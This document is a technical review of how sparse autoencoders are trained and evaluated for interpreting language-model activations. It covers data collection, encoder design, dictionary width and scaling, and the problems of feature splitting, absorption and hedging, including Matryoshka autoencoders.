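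In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the weights sparse instead. After every training step they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. On average these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss, and the one for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging over the preceding text. This suggested that a long enough list would dilute the average and mislead the model. Long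 lists did mislead it, and they also misled ordinary models of similar ability.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors work best on solid blocks of numbers. Some nodes still mix concepts, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as a challenge a year later. Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models to ever reach the frontier. Anyone who wants to understand a leading model therefore has to work with the existing dense one.

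### Site and layer

Researchers usually record activations from the residual stream, the MLP layer or the attention layer. Bricken and colleagues used MLP neurons. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used the residual streams of GPT-2 small and of models in the GPT-4 series. McDougall and colleagues cover the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

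The same relative error does more harm at some sites than at others. When the *Gemma Scope* team replaced activations with the autoencoder's copies, the language model's loss rose most for the residual stream, although relative reconstruction error was similar at all three sites. This is probably because later layers receive all earlier results through the stream, while one layer's output is only a small part of it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found instead that attention outputs were the hardest to replace in Qwen3-1.7B. The two projects recorded attention at different points, before the layer's final matrix in Gemma 2 and after it in Qwen3, so the results are not directly comparable.

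For the GPT-4 series, Gao and colleagues chose a layer five sixths of the way through the network, late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised in predicting the next token. In GPT-2 small, they used layer 8, three quarters of the way through, and compared it with other layers. Latents from early layers were easier to explain by simple token patterns, while later layers were better for finding known concepts such as sentiment. Dictionaries for the last layer were noticeably worse. Because this comparison covers one small model, the five-sixths rule is only a reasonable starting point.

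### Which text, and how much

A dictionary can only contain features that occur in the recorded text. A dictionary trained without Korean text will have no latent for Korean, however well the model handles the language. Rare features are also hard to learn. In 8 billion tokens, a feature present on one token in a million occurs about 8,000 times, but one present on one in a billion occurs about eight times. Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer features as they enlarged their dictionaries, even in a model with 512 neurons. They warn that training a dictionary for a large model might require a substantial fraction of the model's own training text.

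The usual choice is therefore text similar to the language model's training data. For Gemma 3 models tuned for conversation, McDougall et al. also collected user prompts, had the models write replies, and continued training the autoencoders on the resulting conversations. For instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, He et al. used only educational web pages. They still found latents that could steer the models towards refusing requests, so some features that matter in conversation can be learned from other kinds of text.

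Latents can also reflect the text more than the model, even when they have clear descriptions. As a control, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on activations from a transformer with randomised weights. Its median latent scored higher on automated interpretability than the median latent from the real model. Many of its latents fired on a single token, which is easy to describe. But descriptions of these latents were no better than chance at predicting which tokens they promoted, as one would expect from random weights.

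The amount of data needed depends on what the dictionary is for, since a sample large enough to compare reconstruction errors may be too small to support claims about particular latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 million to 500 million activations. With 25 or 50 million, reconstructions were generally about as good as with 500 million. But in one set-up for Gemma 2 2B, just 2% of latents closely matched one in the 500-million dictionary after 5 million activations, and 29% did after 50 million. Some mismatch is expected, because dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points also differ.

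Ghosh and colleagues also tried keeping activations that were as far apart as possible instead of a random sample. This made latents easier to describe in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse. A sample chosen this way contains too many unusually long vectors and doesn't reflect how often each kind of activation occurs.

### Sampling and shuffling

Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages and sampled 250 tokens from each. This gave 10 billion vectors, of which they used just over 8 billion, each only once. Tokens from the same passage tend to share a topic and a language, so they shuffled the vectors to mix many passages in every training batch. *Gemma Scope* shuffled within buckets of about a million activations and suggests, without testing it, that a complete shuffle would not help much.

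Gao and colleagues collected activations from contexts of only 64 tokens, which excludes any feature that depends on text further back. They found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the residual stream contains more features there. An autoencoder that reconstructs activations well on short contexts may therefore do worse on long documents.

### Centring and scaling

Squared error gives long vectors more weight than short ones. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the residual stream vector at the first token is more than ten times as long as those at other positions. If the autoencoder makes the same relative error everywhere, the first token contributes over 100 times as much to the loss as any other token. That vector seems to serve mainly to receive attention when a later token has nothing relevant to look up. *Gemma Scope* leaves out activations at beginning-of-text,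 end-of-text and padding tokens.

Gao and colleagues instead normalised every vector. They subtracted the mean $\bar x$ of its entries from each entry and divided by the resulting length:

$$\tilde{\mathbf x}=\frac{\mathbf x-\bar x\mathbf 1}{\lVert \mathbf x-\bar x\mathbf 1\rVert_2}.$$

Every token then has a vector of length one and counts about equally, but any information in the original length is lost.

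McDougall and colleagues divide all vectors from a given site by the same number, chosen so that their average squared length is 1. This preserves the differences in length between tokens. The main benefit is that the same training settings can be used across layers and sites, even though typical lengths vary between them by orders of magnitude. Without scaling, vectors ten times longer would have a hundred times the reconstruction error but the same L0, so a given L0 penalty would have a hundredth of the weight relative to the error. After training, they build the scaling factor into the autoencoder's weights so that users can feed in the model's raw activations. This would not work with Gao and colleagues' method, which uses a different divisor for each token.

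### Storing the vectors

Activations take up far more space than the text that produced them. At two bytes per number, the 8 billion vectors of Bricken and colleagues need

$$8\times10^9\times 512\times 2\ \text{bytes}\approx 8.2\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes},$$

or about 8 terabytes. For Gemma 2 9B, whose vectors are longer, the *Gemma Scope* team used four bytes per number and needed about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes) for a single site in a single layer. The whole project took about 20 pebibytes, roughly 200 times as much.

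Because the model is frozen, stored activations stay valid, and researchers can reuse them for every autoencoder they train at that site. *Gemma Scope* estimates that storing them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. The disks must also be fast, because training a single autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B at full speed requires reading more than a gibibyte per second. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this storage by running text through the model during training and keeping only a temporary buffer of activations. This suits researchers who already know which settings they want, because any later training run requires running the language model again.

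## The encoder and decoder, step by step

A sparse autoencoder needs only two matrix multiplications, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. This means it takes little compute to run, but also that the encoder can only approximate the best sparse code.

### The forward pass

For an activation $\mathbf x$ with $n$ entries and a dictionary of $m$ latents, Bricken and colleagues compute the code $\mathbf f$ and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf x}$ as

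$$\mathbf f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf x-\mathbf b_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf f+\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, activations have 2,304 entries. With 16,384 latents, the steps are:

| Step | Result | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the decoder bias | 2,304 numbers | $\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}$: 2,304 |
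| Multiply by the encoder matrix | 16,384 numbers | $W_{\text{enc}}$: 16,384 × 2,304 |
| Add the encoder bias | 16,384 numbers | $\mathbf b_{\text{enc}}$: 16,384 |
| Apply ReLU | 16,384 numbers, most of them zero | none |
| Multiply by the decoder matrix | 2,304 numbers | $W_{\text{dec}}$: 2,304 × 16,384 |
| Add the decoder bias back | 2,304 numbers | $\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}$ again |

Each latent has one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The dot product of the row with the centred activation, plus the latent's bias, determines whether the latent fires and how strongly. The column is the latent's direction $\mathbf d_i$ in the dictionary.

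The two matrices have $2\times 2{,}304\times 16{,}384=75{,}497{,}472$ entries, and the biases add 18,688, for a total of about 75.5 million parameters, roughly 3% of the size of the language model. The smallest *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for this site have this shape and add one learned threshold per latent. The widest have 64 times as many latents and about 4.8 billion parameters, more than Gemma 2 2B has.

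Most of an autoencoder's computation is in the encoder. Any latent might fire, so the encoder has to compute all 16,384 dot products, which takes 37.7 million multiplications per token. The decoder only needs the columns of the active latents, so with an L0 of 100 it does 230,400 multiplications.

### The two biases

The average activation is usually far from zero. Without a decoder bias, the autoencoder would have to use some of its few active latents to reproduce this average for every token. Bricken and colleagues start the bias at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to the vectors, and let training adjust it.

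It is less obvious why the encoder should subtract the same bias. Since

$$W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf x-\mathbf b_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf b_{\text{enc}}=W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf x+(\mathbf b_{\text{enc}}-W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}),$$

an encoder bias could do the same job alone. The *Gemma Scope* team makes use of this after training by folding the subtraction into the encoder bias, so that users can skip a step. The subtraction therefore only affects how training goes. Bricken and colleagues found that it mattered on toy problems with an offset, where the autoencoder failed unless they put a learned bias at both ends. Cunningham and colleagues used only an encoder bias. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that biases made no significant difference to sparse autoencoders, but their artificial features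 were positive as often as negative, so the data had no offset to remove.

The encoder bias can also act as a threshold. With a bias of −0.3, a latent fires only if its dot product exceeds 0.3. This keeps the latent off when other features produce a small dot product, but it also lowers the latent's value by 0.3 when its own feature is present.

### Unit length and non-negative values

If the directions can have any length, training can shrink the L1 penalty without reducing the number of active latents. Doubling the length of $\mathbf d_i$ and halving $f_i$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that latent's contribution to the penalty, and training could repeat this until the penalty almost vanished. Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. therefore keep every direction at length one. This also makes latents comparable, since a value of 3 always means that the latent adds a vector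 of length 3.

The simplest way to keep the directions at a fixed length is to rescale them after every training step. But rescaling undoes part of each update, and the optimiser, Adam, still uses the full gradients to calculate later updates. Bricken and colleagues got a slightly lower loss by removing the part of the gradient that points along each direction before the update, since that part would only change the direction's length. *Gemma Scope* removes this part of the gradient before each update and rescales the directions afterwards.

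ReLU makes the latents non-negative, which fits the idea that a feature is either absent or present to some degree. For example, a latent for Korean text can be zero or positive, but a negative value would have no clear meaning. A property with two opposite poles therefore needs two latents. The constraint may have little effect when an autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest values. Gao and colleagues apply ReLU in this design too, but training went the same way without it because the largest values were almost always positive.

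### Tied and untied weights

Cunningham and colleagues tied the two matrices, setting $W_{\text{enc}}=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}$, so that each latent uses the same vector to detect a feature and to represent it. They expected the two vectors to be similar even without tying. Tying also halves the number of parameters held in memory, to about 37.8 million in the Gemma example, and leaves only one vector per latent to interpret. They saw no harm from tying on residual stream activations, but somewhat worse results on MLP activations.

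Bricken and colleagues, who worked on MLP activations, left the encoder and decoder matrices untied. Three of their latents responded to different kinds of base64 text and had similar decoder directions. The encoder rows of these latents pointed further apart, which helped keep one kind of base64 text from activating the latents for the others.

Untying the encoder from the decoder helps when feature directions overlap. For example, let $\mathbf d_1=(1,0)$ and $\mathbf d_2=(0.6,0.8)$. If only the second feature is present, a tied encoder gives the first latent a value of $\mathbf d_1\cdot\mathbf d_2=0.6$ when it should be 0. An untied encoder can use the row $(1,-0.75)$ for the first latent. Its dot product with $\mathbf d_1$ is 1 and with $\mathbf d_2$ is 0, so the second feature no longer affects the first latent. The cosine similarity between this row and $\mathbf d_1$ is 0.8.

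Neel Nanda's *Open source replication and commentary* repeats the method of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model. Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction, excluding the roughly 60% of latents that almost never fired. He distinguishes a "detection" direction from a "representation" direction, and argues that the two should coincide only when all the representation directions are at right angles to one another.

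The figure shows that the encoder and decoder separate during training when they are free to, but it doesn't show that the resulting latents are better. Gao and colleagues and *Gemma Scope* both initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and then let the two diverge.

### Interference with three directions

Untying the weights only solves the problem completely if there are no more directions than dimensions. Take the three directions at 120 degrees to each other and the input $\mathbf d_1+\mathbf d_2$, for which the right code is $(1,1,0)$. Each pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5, so a tied encoder without biases computes

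$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbf d_1\cdot(\mathbf d_1+\mathbf d_2)&=1-0.5=0.5,\\
\mathbf d_2\cdot(\mathbf d_1+\mathbf d_2)&=-0.5+1=0.5,\\
\mathbf d_3\cdot(\mathbf d_1+\mathbf d_2)&=-0.5-0.5=-1.
\end{aligned}$$

ReLU sets the last value to zero, and the encoder returns $(0.5,0.5,0)$. The right latents are active, but interference between them has halved their values, so the reconstruction is half as long as the input. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this case, but the input $\mathbf d_1$, for which the encoder correctly returns $(1,0,0)$, would then give $(2,0,0)$.

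No other weights or biases would work either. The first latent should have a value of 1 on the inputs $\mathbf d_1$, $\mathbf d_1+\mathbf d_2$ and $\mathbf d_1+\mathbf d_3$. Adding $\mathbf d_2$ or $\mathbf d_3$ to $\mathbf d_1$ must leave this value unchanged, so the latent's encoder row $\mathbf w$ must satisfy $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf d_2=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf d_3=0$. But the three directions sum to zero, so $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf d_1=0$ as well. The latent then has a value of 1 on every input, including $\mathbf d_2$ alone, where it should be off.

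O'Neill and colleagues prove this in general. If there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active at once, no encoder made of one linear layer and a ReLU can recover every sparse code, even when each code is unique. This is a worst-case result, and such an encoder may still do well on the codes that usually occur. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove a related limit for noisy data. They compare the problem to explaining wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so. A latent computed from only one fixed projection of the input generally can't fully account for such additional evidence.

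### Encoding in more than one step

An encoder can do better if it checks its reconstruction and corrects the code. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions, start from $\mathbf c=0$, and repeat

$$\mathbf c\;\leftarrow\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf c+D^{\top}(\mathbf x-D\mathbf c)\big).$$

The first step gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^{\top}\mathbf x)$, the output of the tied encoder. For the input $\mathbf d_1+\mathbf d_2$, the code goes from $(0.5,0.5,0)$ to $(0.75,0.75,0)$ and then $(0.875,0.875,0)$, and the error halves each time. Classical sparse coding algorithms such as ISTA work like this, with a smaller step size if necessary. They also subtract a small amount from every coefficient at each step to keep the code sparse, as a negative encoder bias does in an autoencoder.

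A sparse autoencoder approximates a longer search in one step. The exact search is NP-hard, so practical search algorithms are also approximate. They either minimise L1 instead of L0 or choose directions greedily, one at a time.

Researchers call the autoencoder's approach amortised because it trains an encoder once instead of solving a new problem for each activation. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

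O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its codes and the true ones. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and optimising the code for each input scored highest.

A better encoder helps much less if the dictionary is wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data and tested them on combinations of features that had never occurred together in training. Performance still fell short when they replaced the encoder with FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, but kept the autoencoder's dictionary. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly. They conclude that learning the dictionary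 is the bottleneck. O'Neill and colleagues similarly found that optimising each code brought little benefit when the autoencoder had to learn its own dictionary.

These tests changed the encoder after training, so they could miss an indirect benefit. The decoder learns from the encoder's codes, so a more accurate encoder during training might lead to a better dictionary.

#### Results on language models

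Training with a stronger encoder has had mixed results on real activations. Chanin (2025), in *Training matching pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, used an encoder that repeatedly picks the latent that best matches what is left of the activation and subtracts its contribution. On Gemma 2 2B, these autoencoders reconstructed activations better than standard ones with the same L0. But their latents were worse at identifying known concepts in text and showed more absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one does. Each pick takes as much computation as a full pass through a standard encoder, and training took about 24 hours instead of two. Chanin describes the comparison as informal and advises against using the method as a first choice.

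A few refinement steps may be better than many. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), the AI model Claude adapted a learned version of ISTA while trying to improve scores on artificial data. A small number of steps helped the latents match the true features, but with more than three, the match got worse even though reconstruction kept improving. The changes have not clearly helped on language models, where one setting that worked on artificial data seemed to break.

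Vafaii and colleagues report the best results so far for an iterative encoder. Their method, BeFOND, refines each code over ten steps, and its learning rule compensates for some features appearing rarely. On Gemma 2 2B with 524,288 latents, a classifier using a single latent was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the best standard autoencoder they trained on the same amount of data. Another iterative method, which used the ordinary optimiser, reached only 75.1%, so iteration alone does not explain the difference. BeFOND needs more computation per activation than a standard autoencoder.

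### Can an encoder be too strong?

Bricken and colleagues worry that classical algorithms are too strong, and the same concern applies to iterative encoders. If an encoder needs fifty rounds of correction to separate two features, the next MLP layer probably cannot separate them, because it reads the residual stream in a single step.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate how large the difference could be for a model with a million features, 100 of which are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a good nonlinear algorithm could recover them from about 920 dimensions, while reading them with dot products alone would take about 20,000. Many models' residual streams fall between the two, at around 4,096 dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues see this as a reason to use stronger algorithms. It also means that such an algorithm could extract far more from the stream than any single layer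 of the model can.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that a model's activations are the product of many layers of computation, so limiting the encoder to one step is too restrictive. In GPT-2 small, latents from an encoder with an extra hidden layer were easier to describe than a standard encoder's. When a language model used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate each latent, the median F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) was 0.83 for the deeper encoder and about 0.6 for the standard one. This shows that the latents follow recognisable patterns in text, but those patterns might still have no effect on GPT-2's later computation.

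Editing the latents is a more direct test. Vafaii and colleagues used a benchmark that changes one attribute of something mentioned in the text, such as a city's country, and checks that its other attributes stay the same. BeFOND scored 0.827, against 0.748 for the best standard autoencoder with the same training budget. So at least some of what this stronger encoder finds affects the model's output.

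An autoencoder with a weak encoder can still find features that the model does not use. Nanda's model had 2,048 neurons in its MLP layer, but the matrix that follows them has only 512 outputs. Three quarters of the dimensions of the neuron activations therefore cannot influence anything later in the model, yet a large part of the autoencoder's weights went into representing them. Nanda suggests training on the MLP output instead, which does not contain those dimensions.

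## Choosing the number of latents

Researchers choose how many latents an autoencoder has, but nobody knows how many features the language model has, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats these as two separate numbers. The number of latents affects what the autoencoder learns as well as how much compute it needs. A dictionary that is too narrow mixes features together, and a wide one tends to split general concepts into pieces.

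### Dictionary sizes since 2023

Bricken and colleagues tried expansion factors from 1 to 256 and did most of their analysis at 8. Dictionaries grew quickly in 2024. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, using 40 billion tokens. They report that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and that only 12 million of them were still firing.

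Both language models are now old, and much later research has used smaller dictionaries on smaller models. In 2026, Vafaii and colleagues trained 524,288 latents on Gemma 2 2B, an expansion factor of 228, while He and colleagues trained about 16,000 and 65,000 on Qwen3-1.7B. These counts are hard to compare because larger models need larger dictionaries. At the same L0, Gao and colleagues needed more latents to reach the same error on a larger model in the GPT-4 series.

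### How error falls with width

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions:

| Latents | Expansion factor | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 2 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 4 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 8 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
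| 12,288 | 16 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 32 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 64 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 128 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The first doubling reduces the error by 18% and the last by only 6%.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to this kind of trend on GPT-4. They used autoencoders that keep exactly $k$ latents active on each token, and trained them until the error stopped improving. With $n$ latents, the error is

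$$L(n,k)=\exp(\alpha+\beta_k\ln k+\beta_n\ln n+\gamma\ln k\,\ln n)+\exp(\zeta+\eta\ln k),$$

where $L$ is a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation. In the first term, the fit gives −0.50 for $\alpha$, 0.26 for $\beta_k$, −0.017 for $\beta_n$ and −0.042 for $\gamma$. In the second, it gives −1.32 for $\zeta$ and −0.085 for $\eta$. Written as powers, the formula becomes

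$$L(n,k)\approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k}+0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The first term is the part of the error that more latents can remove, and $\alpha$ sets its overall size. The constants $\beta_n$ and $\gamma$ determine how fast it falls as $n$ grows. At $k=32$ the exponent of $n$ is about −0.16, so doubling the number of latents removes 11% of this term. At $k=128$ the exponent is −0.22 and doubling removes 14%, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once. The term also falls as $k$ rises in any dictionary with more than about 490 latents, because the negative $\gamma$ then outweighs the positive $\beta_k$.

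The second term does not depend on $n$. It is about 0.20 at $k=32$ and 0.18 at $k=128$; $\zeta$ sets its scale and $\eta$ sets how slowly it falls as $k$ grows. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may come from noise or other structure in the activations that is harder to model. An infinitely wide dictionary could copy every activation, so the term is not a limit on every possible dictionary. The formula applies only when $k$ is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions.

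At $k=32$, the formula gives an error of 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.30 for 16.8 million, so using 128 times as many latents reduces the error by less than a third. Training them also takes far more computation. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$. Doubling the latents therefore requires about 57% more tokens, and each token takes about twice as much computation, so total computation roughly triples.

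#### Why a lower error can mislead

A wider dictionary can describe an activation more precisely even if its latents are no more meaningful. Suppose 32 latents are active on each token. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, there are about $2^{266}$ ways to choose them, so the choice alone can carry up to 266 bits of information. With 16.8 million latents and the same L0, it can carry up to 650 bits. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare reconstruction errors between dictionaries of different widths.

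Wider dictionaries for GPT-2 small also generally did better on other measures, such as whether single latents matched known concepts. But on attention outputs in Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that the wider dictionary preserved the language model's performance less reliably than the narrower one at the same L0. In one layer, it also reconstructed activations unusually badly. They suspect that the extra latents broke up features that the narrower dictionary represented well.

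### Splitting

A broad latent in a narrow dictionary often corresponds to several more specific latents in a wider one, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 latents has one latent for base64 text, while the dictionary of 4,096 has three. One of these fires mainly on letters and another on digits. The third fires on base64 that encodes readable text. This wasn't obvious until they noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The dictionary of 16,384 has many more latents for base64.

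The split between letters and digits reflects a difference in the model's predictions. After a digit, the model is less likely to predict another digit, because the tokenizer would normally have merged the two into one token. Bricken and colleagues had not looked for this distinction and would have missed it with only the narrow dictionary.

Splitting is therefore not necessarily a problem. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a similar case in a *Gemma Scope* dictionary, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and whether one latent or two would be more useful depends on the research question. But someone who wants to detect every token starting with that letter has to find both latents.

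### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because a general latent still exists but fails to fire in some cases. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead and also supplies the "starts with S" direction. That direction is only a small part of the "short" latent's own direction, but the "short" latent fires strongly enough to contribute about as much of it as the general latent normally would.

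The "starts with S" part of the "short" latent's direction affects the model's output. When the model was asked for the first letter of "short", switching off this latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the right answer. Switching it off had no significant effect once the "starts with S" part had been removed from its direction.

Training for sparsity produces this arrangement. Let $\mathbf p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf c$ the direction for "short", at right angles to each other. The word "short" has both features, so if each has strength 1 the activation is $\mathbf p+\mathbf c$. Two dictionaries can reproduce it exactly:

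| Latents | L0 on other words with S | L0 on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf c$ | 1 | 2 |
| $\mathbf p$ and $(\mathbf p+\mathbf c)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 1 |

The second dictionary uses one fewer active latent every time "short" occurs. In the earlier example of Korean recipes, a dictionary needed an additional latent for the combination, because each feature also occurs without the other. Here $\mathbf c$ never occurs without $\mathbf p$, so the merged latent can replace the one for $\mathbf c$.

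Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect even with exactly the right number of latents, using four latents for four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder merged their directions in one latent, and the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

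"A is for Absorption" measured absorption in real models by training a linear classifier to recognise first letters from the activations. It then looked for tokens that the classifier got right but the first-letter latents missed, and checked whether some other latent was responsible for the model's answer. It found absorption in all of the several hundred language model dictionaries it tested. Absorption was more common in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and at a lower L0. The measured rates are probably too low, because the method counts only cases in which the first-letter latents do not fire at all and a single other latent dominates.

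Unlike most concepts, a word's first letter is easy to check. If a latent seemed to detect deception but had a gap like the one for "short", a researcher who looked only at the texts where it fired would miss the gap.

### Hedging

A narrower dictionary has less absorption but introduces a different problem. If it has a latent for only one of two correlated features, that latent also learns part of the other feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this mixing reduces the reconstruction error.

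Suppose an autoencoder has one latent to represent two features at right angles, each with strength 1. The general feature is present alone on 30% of tokens and together with the more specific one on another 10%. If the latent points exactly along the general feature, the average squared error is 0.10, because the autoencoder misses the specific feature on a tenth of all tokens. Turning the latent about 17 degrees towards the specific feature lowers the error to 0.07, because reconstruction gets slightly worse on the 30% but much better on the 10%. An L1 penalty does not prevent this turn when one feature occurs only with the other, because the latent fires on the same tokens in either case. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one takes on a negative amount of the other.

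Chanin and colleagues looked for the same effect in Gemma 2 2B by adding one latent to a dictionary of 8,192 and continuing training. The new latent responded to links to CSS style sheets in HTML. The existing latent whose component along the new latent's direction shrank the most responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly in such links. Its direction had apparently included some of the style-sheet feature before that feature had its own latent.

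They repeated this by adding 64 latents to dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents and measuring how far the old directions moved along the new ones compared with random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it declined with width but was still present at 65,536. They expect some hedging in nearly every dictionary trained on a language model, because even very wide dictionaries seem to miss some features and most features are probably correlated with others. Changing the width therefore reduces one error but increases the other.

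### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train a single dictionary to work at several widths at once. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. For Gemma 2 2B, they put 65,536 latents in a fixed order and require the first 2,048 to reconstruct each activation without the rest. The first 6,144 must also do so, then the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and finally all of them. The loss adds up the five errors:

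$$\mathcal L=\sum_{m}\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}_m\rVert_2^2,\qquad m\in\{2048,\,6144,\,14336,\,30720,\,65536\},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. A further term discourages latents from ceasing to fire.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the one for "short" comes later. If the general latent did not fire on "short", the first group would reconstruct that token badly, and later latents could not reduce that part of the loss. Early latents therefore tend to represent general concepts, and later ones add detail.

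Bussmann and colleagues compared the result with a BatchTopK autoencoder, which keeps only the largest latent values across a batch of tokens. Both had an average L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Relative training time | 1 | about 1.5 |

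Matryoshka latents also isolated concepts better. Switching off the latents for one concept had less effect on classifiers for other concepts. Most Matryoshka scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other designs often got worse. The slightly worse reconstruction may not matter much for the language model, because at higher values of L0 its predictions worsened about equally with both kinds of reconstruction.

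Hedging is a less visible drawback of Matryoshka autoencoders. The first group of latents has to work as a narrow dictionary, and narrow dictionaries mix correlated features. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the right weights can make the two roughly cancel out. In Gemma 2 2B, giving each group three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several scores over both an ordinary autoencoder and a Matryoshka autoencoder with equal weights. Chanin and colleagues could not explain why higher weights for the small groups gave better results on one test of removing unwanted correlations. They do not expect any single set of weights to work for all features.

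Matryoshka latents may also be harder to reproduce. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares dictionaries for GPT-2 small trained from different random starting points. At an L0 of about 32, Matryoshka dictionaries scored 0.71 for consistency and BatchTopK dictionaries scored 0.83. Matryoshka's much lower absorption rate probably matters more to someone who needs a dependable latent for a general concept.

### Is there one correct dictionary?

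Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", which narrower dictionaries summarise. Choosing the right width would then matter less. Leask and colleagues tested a stronger form of this idea. They call a set of latents canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of latents that cannot be broken down further.

One test of whether a dictionary is complete used two dictionaries for GPT-2 small, adding latents from the one of 1,536 to the one of 768. Adding a latent usually reduced the reconstruction error if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. If its similarity to any of them was higher, adding it usually increased the error, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents were new. One of them fires on "make sure" and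 has no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, which reconstructed activations unusually badly wherever that latent was active. The smaller dictionary had therefore missed some information altogether and represented some of it too coarsely.

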